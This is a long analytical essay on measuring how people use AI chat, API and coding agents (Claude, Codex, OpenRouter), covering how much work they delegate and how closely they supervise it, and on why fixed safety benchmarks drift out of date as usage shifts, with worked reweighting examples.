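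According to the same report, augmentation rose only slightly in API traffic. Every record counts as automation, augmentation or neither, so if automation fell sharply, the share that fit neither must have grown a lot. For example, if automation had fallen by 15 percentage points from its August level and augmentation had risen by three, that share would have grown from 11% to 23%.

This makes it doubtful that businesses had started to work more closely with Claude, because that should have shown up as augmentation. The PPC Land trade press article *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. That explanation would fit the arithmetic, but the main text of Anthropic's report doesn't mention such a change to the interaction types.

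Claude Code may have contributed in a different way. The study that found 79% automation labelled whole conversations, while the API sample consists of single exchanges. An exchange from the middle of a coding session might contain only an error message and Claude's next edit. A classifier that sorts records by how the human and the model divide the work could reasonably put such an exchange in none of the five types. As Claude Code's share of the sample grew, the number of these records would grow too, even if programmers were handing over as much work as before.

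Until Anthropic explains the fall, it is weak evidence that businesses have changed how they use Claude. The March report still describes API workflows as "far more likely to be directive" than chat. The 77% from August 2025 probably gives the right general impression of the API, but it is not a current measurement.

### OpenRouter's traffic

All of these API figures describe one company's models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers models from many companies. It analyses over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Developers can use OpenRouter to send requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z.

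The researchers used records of when each request was sent, which model received it and how many tokens it involved, but had no access to its text. To identify topics, they relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. An automatic classifier from Google assigned each of these prompts to topics based on up to its first 1,000 characters, and the researchers combined the topics into broader categories such as programming, role play and translation. These labels are available only from May 2025.

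Programming grew to more than half of usage in a study by Aubakirova and colleagues, according to PaperAgent's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, which overstates the size of the dataset tenfold. That share is close to the "nearly half" reported for Anthropic's API, but Anthropic counts records, while Aubakirova and colleagues count tokens, which gives long requests more weight.

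Programming requests averaged more than 20,000 tokens of input, according to the website Empirical Economics of AI, which summarises research papers. Suppose a service receives ten programming requests of 20,000 tokens each and 190 other requests of 1,000 tokens each. Programming then makes up 5% of requests but 51% of tokens. Real requests vary much more than this, but the example shows how much larger programming's share can be when measured in tokens instead of requests.

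Token counts are a sensible measure of how much computing each use requires, but the better unit for safety depends on the fault. If a model might give one harmful answer per request, testers need to count requests. Tokens could be more useful if the risk grows with the length of the work, as it might when an agent can make a mistake at any step.

The long prompts also create a problem for the labels. At roughly four characters per token, a 20,000-token prompt has about 80,000 characters, and the classifier reads little more than 1% of them. Many API requests open with fixed instructions, so the label may describe the program that sent the request better than it describes what the user wanted.

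Even so, XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*, another summary of the study, reports that programming was the main reason the platform's input tokens quadrupled and output tokens tripled over the year.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Role play made up 52% of their use and programming only 15–20%, so most programming must have gone to closed models such as Claude.

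Much of this role play probably comes from apps in which people chat with invented characters. The app's developer doesn't run the model, so each message goes through the API, but a person types it, much as in consumer chat. Testing an open model only on the coding and office tasks common in Anthropic's API would miss what may be the model's most common use.

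## How much work do people now hand over to agents?

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of people with personal OpenAI accounts used Codex in the four weeks to June 11, 2026. Yet Codex produced about a sixth of the output that all personal accounts got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. The number of people who use agents is therefore a poor guide to how much work agents do.

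OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025 as a tool for programmers, but people now also use Codex and Claude Code to work with documents and data.

### One session, step by step

A small theatre finds that its website still sells tickets for shows that have already started. The manager opens Claude Code in the folder that holds the site's software and asks Claude to fix the problem. The session might go like this:

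| Stage | What Claude does | Tool calls | Where the manager looks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Searches the project, reads several files and works out which one controls ticket sales | 12 | Claude asks whether to hide these shows or only stop the sale, and the manager chooses to stop the sale |
| Making the change | Edits two files, writes a test, gets an error because the server uses another time zone, edits again and reruns the tests | 17 | The manager reads a short summary and asks for different wording on the button |
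| Adjusting it | Changes the wording and reruns the tests | 5 | The manager tries the page in a browser and tells Claude to publish it |
| Publishing | Saves the change to the project's history, uploads the new version and checks that the site loads | 6 | The manager reads a confirmation |

The manager in this invented example has written four short messages, and Claude has made 40 tool calls. Those proportions come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts. On average, Claude took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words in response to each prompt. In about 2% of sessions, it averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

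How often the manager checks the work also depends on the settings. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action, which could mean 40 more decisions for the manager. If the manager turns on automatic approval, Claude stops only at the four points in the table, unless the manager is watching and interrupts it.

Anthropic also used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The classifier separated planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

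Execution decisions can still matter to people outside the session. In the theatre's case, Claude has to decide what happens to a customer who is still entering card details when the show begins, and the manager may never learn that there was a choice to make.

Users who know more about a task seem to hand over more of it at once. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve. Much of this gap probably comes from the kinds of task that experts bring. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the scale went with only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with about 140% more without the controls.

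Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing documents together rose from about 10% to 20%. A growing share of sessions therefore either looks like the last row of the table, where a mistake can reach the public immediately, or has little to do with code.

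These figures leave out "headless" use, in which a person or a program starts Claude Code with a single prompt and no conversation follows. Anthropic says this and other non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. People probably supervise this kind of use least, so the averages likely understate how much work they hand over.

### How closely do people watch?

Claude Code usually works only briefly before a person can check on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

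The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suspects that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers may have started with smaller jobs.

Running time is only a rough measure of delegation, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Approvals and interruptions show more directly how people supervise an agent. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

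Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. At four turns a session, that is roughly one interruption every three sessions instead of one every five. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

This is plausible, though an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely users watch.

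Claude also stops on its own. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, as in the theatre example, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. So some of this supervision depends on the model recognizing when it should ask.

Anthropic can see only individual tool calls from the agents its API customers build. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The figure for all calls was 73%, which is probably too high because Claude, which labelled the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks tend to get less step-by-step checking because approving every step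 becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### The same output in chat and in Claude Code

People may delegate more to agents because they give agents different tasks, or because they hand over the same tasks more completely. In its June report, Anthropic tried to separate these explanations by comparing Claude Code with chat and Cowork. On its autonomy scale, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored high.

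Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy on average. About two thirds of that difference, or 0.25 points, arose because people delegated the same kinds of output more fully. The rest came from a different mix of outputs. Blog posts are the clearest example of fuller delegation, taking 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the gap was 0.53 points.

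The gap of 0.37 can't be compared directly with the difference between 13 rounds and one prompt, because the two measure different things. Someone could spend 13 rounds on tiny wording changes to a post whose subject, structure and argument Claude had chosen. It is also hard to say what a gap of 0.37 means in practice, because its scale has no natural unit.

The choice of model might explain part of the gap. Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a cheaper class of model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But the comparison doesn't follow the same people across products, and people who choose Claude Code may already like to delegate more.

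### How many people, and how much of the work?

Johnston and colleagues measured how many active users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex at least once in the previous 28 days, and what share of the two products' output tokens came from Codex. Organisational accounts are those on OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans.

| Accounts, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
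|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Combining the two columns shows that, on personal accounts, the average Codex user got at least 20 times as much output from Codex as the average active user got from ChatGPT. On organisational accounts, the ratio was about ten.

The same imbalance exists within a single profession. The average engineer at a customer organisation got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, yet Codex produced 88.3% of these engineers' combined tokens. Many of them didn't use Codex at all, and those who did generated far more text. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%, so a report could fairly describe their use of Codex as either slight or substantial, depending on the measure.

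An agent uses many of its tokens on commands, failed attempts and rewrites, so producing ten times as many tokens doesn't necessarily mean doing ten times as much useful work. Not every use of Codex is delegation, either. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns involved at least one external tool, but so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Because ChatGPT has so many more users, quite possibly most of OpenAI's tool-using turns still happen there.

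Both the number of users and the size of their tasks are growing quickly. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. To measure task size, Johnston and colleagues took a small sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced human.

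In December 2025, 35.4% of these Codex users sent at least one request that would take a human an hour or more. By May 2026, the share was 70.2%. For requests of eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These shares are based on each person's largest request of the month. They would rise even if people just sent more requests of the same kinds, because each person would have more chances to send a big one. That probably doesn't explain all of a twelvefold increase, but the shares don't mean that a quarter of requests are now a day's work. Within a session, people tend to start with a big request and follow it with small ones. The first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work.

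Most Codex users outside OpenAI still work with one agent at a time. In the week before June 11, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of personal users never had two agents running at once. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point in the week. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use the tools and ran training sessions to encourage their use, so use at other companies may not develop the same way, even with the same software.

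### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's employees hand over even more work. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Agent hours had passed human hours only in March (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The ratio reached 19 to one in the research teams, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study.

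The ratio depends on what the study counts. It includes only interactive sessions that employees ran themselves, and leaves out any wait of more than 30 minutes. It adds up the time of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task, so one instruction that sets ten subagents working for an hour counts as ten hours. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the study assumes employees work a 40-hour week. The true ratio would be lower if staff worked longer, and higher if it included agents that run without anyone directing them.

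For a 40-hour week, a six-to-one ratio means 240 agent hours per employee, or 48 per working day. That is far more than at OpenAI, where the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11. Much of the difference may come from comparing Anthropic's average with OpenAI's median. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day by having several agents active at once, and a few such users can raise an average substantially. The typical Anthropic employee probably has fewer than six agents running through the day.

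Agent hours also have no upper limit, because someone who already uses Claude for everything can keep adding agents. The share of a person's work that involves AI, by contrast, can't pass 100%. In an earlier study, Anthropic's employees estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work.

Agents can write more than their users have time to read. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so engineers must rely on spot checks, automatic tests or other agents to review most of what their agents produce.

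Waiting for a person took up about 80% of the time in employees' Claude sessions. One employee complained of having "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The share of sessions in which employees worked on managing agents, such as by writing plans or building monitoring tools for them, rose from 10% to 22%.

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. That may be true of software companies, but few employers make the agent their staff use, and most have to pay another company for every token. It is therefore hard to say when, if ever, a ratio of six to one would make sense elsewhere.

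### How much depends on the work?

An agent can spend hours on something trivial, and a single chat answer can affect a court case. The best recent evidence on the stakes comes from chat. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026, without Claude Code or Cowork. A classifier considered whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do, and then placed each task in one of four tiers:

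- **Ephemeral (20%):** private tasks that the user can fully reverse.
- **Operational (24%):** tasks with moderate stakes, mostly within a team.
- **Consequential (44%):** tasks that affect outsiders, are hard to undo or have a large internal impact.
- **High stakes (12%):** irreversible tasks, or ones with major public, financial or legal effects.

About a third of conversations contained no task to rate, so the high-stakes tier is roughly 8% of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes tasks, at about 24%.

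In chat, people mostly keep control of this work. The human led in 72% of conversations, and Claude worked largely on its own in 18.2%. It did so most often when making slide decks (58.7%) and converting documents between formats (53.3%), where mistakes are easy to catch. Users were less likely to take the answer unchanged in high-stakes conversations, which averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones.

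It is unclear whether people are equally careful with agents. On Anthropic's API, human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, though a complex task isn't necessarily one with high stakes. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of nearly a million tool calls made through the API, and Claude rated the vast majority as low-risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

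The figure is low partly because it counts single actions. If every task took 40 tool calls and included at most one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls would mean that about one task in three included such an action. In the theatre's session, 39 of the 40 calls could be harmless searches, edits and tests, and the other would still publish the new ticket page to customers.

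## How far can these figures be trusted and compared?

Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, and contrasted this with about a third of work-related Claude conversations. Both figures could be right, because they come from different users, use different definitions of coding, and are shares of different totals.

### Why coding looks so much bigger on Claude

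The Claude figure comes from Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. They put 37.2% of the conversations in O\*NET's computer and mathematical category, which includes IT support and mathematics as well as programming. The closest match for ChatGPT combines programming, mathematical calculation and data analysis, which together make up 7.6% of messages.

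Handa and colleagues also kept only conversations that might involve an occupational task, so their total excludes chats about a break-up, for example, which OpenAI's includes. A fairer comparison for the Claude figure is with ChatGPT's work messages, of which Technical Help made up 18% in mid-2024 and just over 10% a year later. This reduces the gap from about eight times to between two and four times. The filters still don't match exactly, since a student's homework script could count as an occupational task but not as a work message.

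The products OpenAI left out explain less of this gap than one might expect. Its sample excludes business plans, the API and Codex, but Handa and colleagues also looked only at chat, and Codex existed for just the last few months of the ChatGPT sample. Missing products matter more for comparisons made today, and for some professions. *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure* (Coverdale, 2026) ranked 15 groups of British occupations by how much people used Claude for their tasks, relative to the number of workers. Legal work came ninth, although a well-known theoretical measure put it first. Coverdale points out that British law firms mostly buy Microsoft Copilot, and Anthropic's data doesn't include what lawyers ask Copilot.

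Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who uses Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude usage rose* reports three surveys of US adults from March and April 2026, in which only 3.0% to 4.4% had used Claude in the past week. When Anthropic surveyed its users that spring, about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. That survey left out infrequent users and included people who use Claude Code, so it probably overstates how technical the chat users are.

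Such a difference in users could produce a gap about as large as the one observed. Suppose people in computing jobs ask about code in 80% of their work conversations, everyone else does so in 10%, and everyone has the same number of work conversations. Coding would then make up 31% of work conversations on a service where 30% of users have computing jobs, and 13% on a service where 4% do.

### What counts as one use?

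In a hypothetical group of 100 people who use AI in the same week, 95 only chat, never about code, and each has four conversations of three messages. The other five only use a coding agent, for eight sessions each.

The agent's sessions follow the averages that Anthropic found for Claude Code: four prompts per session, each followed by ten actions and 2,400 words (about 3,200 tokens) of output. We assume that each action takes one request to the model with 20,000 tokens of input, and that each chat message takes one request with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output.

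| What is counted | Chat | Coding agent | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Sessions | 380 | 40 | 10% |
| Messages typed by people | 1,140 | 160 | 12% |
| Requests to the model | 1,140 | 1,600 | 58% |
| Output tokens | 342,000 | 512,000 | 60% |
| All tokens | 1.5 million | 32.5 million | 96% |

Coding makes up anywhere from 5% to 96% of the same week's use, depending on what is counted. The share is much higher for requests than for typed messages, because a coding agent keeps sending requests after the person stops typing. It rises sharply again for input tokens, because the agent sends much of the project and the earlier conversation with each request.

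The right row to use depends on the question. For example, a developer who wants to know how many customers could run into a coding fault should count users.

Published studies don't always count what their labels suggest. Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they drew conversations at random and took one message from each. A conversation with two messages therefore seems to have had the same chance of being sampled as one with 40, which makes the 4.2% closer to a share of conversations. If so, the unit of counting explains little of the gap with Claude. For part of their analysis, they instead took at most six messages from each user, which stops heavy users from dominating the result.

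Anthropic's two main series also use different units, so coding's share of Claude.ai conversations (a third) can't be compared directly with its share of API records (nearly half).

### One job, many records

If the theatre manager had fixed the ticket page by chatting with Claude, Anthropic would have counted one conversation and given it one main task. In Claude Code, the same job takes at least 40 requests, any of which could be included in the API sample. Anthropic explains in its March report that the classifier labels each request in that sample as a separate task. The search for the cause might count as diagnosing a software problem, the edit as modifying software to correct errors, and the new button as maintaining a website.

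Counting each API request as a separate record gives long agent sessions a lot of weight. Suppose 500 of 1,000 records are about coding, and 400 of those come from ten Claude Code sessions of 40 requests each. If each session is one job and so is each remaining record, the sample contains 610 jobs, of which 110 are coding. Coding then makes up 50% of records but 18% of jobs.

Splitting also makes API use look more varied. Anthropic says this is why the ten most common tasks hardly gained share between November and February, even though coding grew. Some parts of a coding job may not count as coding. If the theatre's agent drafts a notice to customers about the change, the classifier could reasonably label that request as office work.

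### Which weeks, and whose conversations?

In a random sample of a million conversations, a share of 35% has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, so chance has almost no effect on these results. The bigger risk is that the sample comes from an unusual week or leaves out certain people.

Until its June report, Anthropic took each sample over about a week. The August 2025 sample ran from August 4 to 11 (The Decoder, *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*), when many schools were closed. The next ran from November 13 to 20, when most were open. Educational tasks rose from 12% to 15% of Claude.ai conversations between the two samples, probably partly because more schools were open.

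In February 2026, coursework fell by 7 percentage points overall. According to a footnote in the March report, it fell by 5 points in countries where school was in session and by 12 points where most students were on break, so the holidays account for roughly 2 of the 7 points. Anthropic also mentions that its Super Bowl advertisements came out around the same time and brought in many first-time users, which may account for some of the other 5 points.

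OpenAI's samples cover every month, so they are less affected by unusual weeks, but they leave out people who opted out of model training. Programmers with confidential code have a good reason to opt out. If a fifth of all messages came from people who opted out, and a fifth of those messages were about coding, coding's true share of ChatGPT messages would be 7.4% instead of 4.2%. That would be a serious error, but far too small to close the gap with Claude. The daily counts of work messages come from the same sample, so they have the same weakness.

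Privacy rules also remove rare uses. Anthropic's February data release, which builds on Handa and colleagues' work, contains 74 conversations from Andorra but gives an interaction type for only 58 of them, presumably because the other types had too few conversations to publish. Rare O\*NET tasks can disappear in the same way. Anthropic calculates each occupation group's share from classified tasks only, so losing these tasks probably inflates coding's share slightly, since so much coding falls under a few very common tasks.

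### How much do labelling errors matter?

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake: it misses messages that belong in a category, and it adds messages that don't. The share it reports is

reported share = (hit rate × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)).

If a classifier catches 90% of the messages that belong in a category and wrongly adds 1% of the rest, a category with a true share of 33% comes out at 30%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a category with a true share of 0.4%, OpenAI's figure for games and role play, comes out at 1.4%, more than three times the true share. Estimates of rare uses therefore deserve much less trust than estimates of common ones, even when the same classifier produced both.

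Labelling errors are very unlikely to explain the difference between the coding figures. OpenAI's classifier would have had to miss about seven of every eight coding messages to report 4.2% if the true share was 33%.

For labels that call for more judgement, changing the classifier can shift the figures as much as a real change in use. Appel and colleagues labelled their August 2025 sample with Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the one used for the previous report, and it classified 49% of conversations as automation. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, classified 45% of the same sample that way. In the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues give 41% for a year earlier, so the new classifier may account for about half of the apparent rise. They checked for this effect and found that directive use had still risen significantly with the older model.

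### Companies studying their own products

OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to sample, how to label it and which results to headline. Both publish downloadable data, but it consists of finished labels. As Coverdale points out, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its system grouped the conversations correctly.

There is little sign that the companies hide inconvenient results. OpenAI reported that work had become a smaller share of ChatGPT use, which doesn't help it sell ChatGPT as a business tool. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that experienced users might automate more, but reported in March 2026 that they work with Claude more collaboratively. It is harder to check how the companies choose which results to emphasize, since a company can pick the unit that makes a trend look most impressive.

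Outside evidence helps in checking the companies' figures. The two projects that collected conversations directly from ChatGPT users did not rely on either company's sampling or categories, and their results on health agreed. Anthropic has also run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. The groups chose the questions but received only aggregate results, so they still had to rely on Anthropic's system for the answers.

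### The 35% that doesn't fit

The March report gives two figures for computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai that are hard to reconcile: a 35% share in February and an 18% fall since August. The August share was 36.9%, so a drop to 35% is a fall of only 5%. If the 18% means percentage points, the February share would be 19%, even further from the reported 35%.

The likely explanation is the change from O\*NET's 2010 occupation codes to its 2019 ones. If Anthropic calculated the 18% fall with the new codes, August's share must have been about 43% under those codes. If it used the old codes, February's share was about 30% under them. Either way, the new codes would have to make the category about 16% larger, which is a lot for a revision, so this explanation is an inference.

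The plans covered may have changed too. The February data lists the Free, Pro and Max plans, while Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) lists only Free and Pro for November. Max is the most expensive of the three and probably attracts more programmers, so adding its users would hide part of a fall in coding.

Anthropic publishes counts for individual tasks, so grouping the August and February counts under the same codes would show whether this explanation is right. The 18% fall is probably a better guide to the trend than the other published figure, because a comparison over time should use one set of codes.

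### Which trends hold up?

Coding makes up a larger share of chat on Claude.ai than on ChatGPT under every definition considered here. API traffic is also more automated than chat. In August 2025 the gap was 28 percentage points, whereas using a different classifier made a difference of only four. The gap doesn't seem to depend on counting single records either, since Anthropic's earlier study of coding labelled whole conversations and still found much more automation in Claude Code than on Claude.ai.

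Agent use has grown in both the number of Codex users and the size of the tasks they hand over. Agents' share of AI use depends almost entirely on the unit of measurement. Only a tiny share of personal users use Codex, but it accounts for a much larger share of personal users' output.

The fall in work's share of ChatGPT use is well supported for consumer accounts, since it appears in both the original study and the enlarged series. It may not hold for OpenAI's products as a whole, because OpenAI leaves company accounts out of the series. When an employee switches from a personal account to a company one, their work messages drop out of the data, and work's measured share falls even though they still use ChatGPT for work.

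The rise of personal use on Claude.ai in early 2026 depends heavily on which week Anthropic sampled. The claim that automation had overtaken augmentation there in August 2025 depends on which model classified the conversations. With Sonnet 4, automation led by 49% to 47%. With Sonnet 3.7, automation was 45%, so augmentation was still ahead unless the older model also placed far more conversations in neither class.

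## How does a change in use make a fixed safety test outdated?

Most public safety tests use a fixed set of prompts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are published tests that outsiders can run on a model, and found that 89% used fixed data.

The people who build these benchmarks seem to update them rarely. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Four hadn't changed their benchmark since publishing it and had no plans to. One had meant to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it. Another said an update would need new data, which was hard to get. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and most of the five came from the researchers' own contacts, but neither problem sounds unusual.

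Fixed prompts let a developer compare a new model with the previous one on identical questions. But it is a mistake to read the result as a forecast of how often users will see a failure.

### The failure rate as a weighted average

A model's overall failure rate depends on how often it fails at each kind of request and on how common each kind is:

overall failure rate = (share of kind 1 × failure rate for kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × failure rate for kind 2) + …

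The model's overall failure rate is R = Σ sₖfₖ, where sₖ is the share of requests of kind k, fₖ is the model's failure rate on those requests, and the shares add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model fails at 2 of every 100,000 chat requests and 40 of every 100,000 agent requests. Agent requests then grow from 5% of all requests to 40%.

| | Failures per 100,000 | Old share | New share | Adds to old total | Adds to new total |
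|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2 | 95% | 60% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Agent work | 40 | 5% | 40% | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| All requests | | 100% | 100% | 3.9 | 17.2 |

The overall failure rate has more than quadrupled, although the model hasn't changed. A test with the old mix of prompts will keep giving 3.9. This more than fourfold error is larger than the average error of about 2.4× that Williams and colleagues measured when they used old public chats to forecast failures in ChatGPT, but their forecasts covered only chat.

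Now suppose the developer releases a model that fails half as often at both kinds of request. On the old test, failures fall from 3.9 to just under 2 per 100,000 requests. But users have meanwhile moved to the new mix, on which the new model fails 8.6 times per 100,000 requests. The developer could truthfully announce that failures on its test had halved, even though users were encountering them more than twice as often as before.

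An old mix can also favour the wrong model. Suppose a rival model fails at 4 of every 100,000 chat requests and 10 of every 100,000 agent requests. On the old mix, it fails slightly more often than the original model, at 4.3 requests per 100,000 against 3.9. On the new mix, it fails much less often, at 6.4 against 17.2. The two models are level when agent work makes up just over 6% of requests, so a very small change in use would have reversed the ranking.

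If a model fails equally often at every kind of task, changes in how much people use it for each one don't make a test outdated. Otherwise, an old test can overstate failures as well as understate them. For example, forbidden sexual content is probably rarer in coding than in chat, so as agent work grows, an old test might overstate how often users see it.

The shares and the failure rates have to use the same unit. In the invented week from the previous section, a coding agent accounted for 12% of the messages people typed but 58% of the requests to the model. If the 40 failures per 100,000 are failures per request, the right share is 58%, and the overall rate is 24 per 100,000. Using the share of typed messages by mistake would give 6.6.

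The right shares also differ between customers. Codex produces a much larger share of the output on organisational accounts than on personal ones, so the same model could have quite different overall failure rates for the two groups on the same day.

### Three faults in an old test

In the example, the test had the right failure rate for each kind of request and only each kind's share of requests was out of date, which is the easiest fault to fix.

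A change in use is harder to notice when the requests change but their category keeps the same name. A coding prompt in a 2023 test might be a few lines of code with a question about them, whereas a coding request now may involve a whole repository (the full set of files for a software project).

Suppose coding stays at 30% of requests, but half of it moves from short snippets of code to repositories. A usage study that measures only coding's share of requests would find no change. Suppose also that the model fails at 40 of every 100,000 requests that involve a repository and 2 of every 100,000 other requests. The overall failure rate then rises from 2 to 7.7 per 100,000, but a test whose coding prompts are all snippets would still give 2.

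Chat requests can also change within a category. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of benchmarks rely on single exchanges, whereas the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected averaged six turns per conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests with conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. A test of single questions about self-harm would cover the same subject but couldn't show whether a model notices intent that emerges over several messages.

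Sometimes a test has no prompts for a kind of use. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A test of medical misinformation from a few years earlier might well contain nothing about them. The formula is then missing a term, and anyone who reads the test's average as the overall failure rate implicitly assumes that the model fails at the missing use as often as at everything else. In the first example, a test with only chat prompts would give 2 failures per 100,000 when the true rate was 17.2.

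Li and colleagues also discuss "concept shift", a change in what people consider harmful. This affects the grading more than the prompts, because testers could have a perfect sample of current requests and still grade the responses by an outdated standard.

### What reweighting can repair

If a test is wrong only in the share it gives each kind of request, testers can correct the result without writing new prompts. They calculate the failure rate for each kind and average these rates, weighted by each kind's current share of use. They get the same answer if they weight each prompt by its kind's current share of use divided by that kind's share of the test.

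If a test has 950 chat prompts and 50 agent prompts, but traffic is now 60% chat and 40% agent work, each chat prompt needs a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and each agent prompt a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8, to match that traffic.

The corrected result is less precise, because so much of it now depends on 50 prompts. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

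Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 3,580, so the effective sample size is about 280. The reweighted test is about as precise as a test with 280 prompts drawn at random from current use. This figure overstates the precision when most failures happen in agent work. With the failure rates in the first example, the result would be only about as precise as one from 130 randomly drawn prompts. Testers who expect agent work to grow can reduce this loss by giving it a larger share of the test prompts than its current share of use.

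The effective sample size can also be high when a test misses much of current use. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of consumer survey panels, treats anything above 10% of the original sample as adequate overlap, and the test above passes easily at 28%. But the paper cautions that the measure can be misleadingly high when two groups barely overlap. In an extreme case, a test has 1,000 chat prompts and no agent prompts. Every prompt gets the same weight, so the formula gives a perfect effective sample size of 1,000. The test still covers only 60% of use, and no choice of weights can change that.

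*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) mathematically analyzes test scores weighted to match deployment. The method assumes that every kind of use in deployment also occurs in the test, and that within each kind, the model's results follow the same pattern in both. A test breaks the first assumption if it lacks a current use, and the second if its coding prompts are all old snippets.

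Testers could fix the snippet problem by separating coding prompts about snippets from those about repositories, but only if the test already contains some repository prompts and someone has measured how common each kind is.

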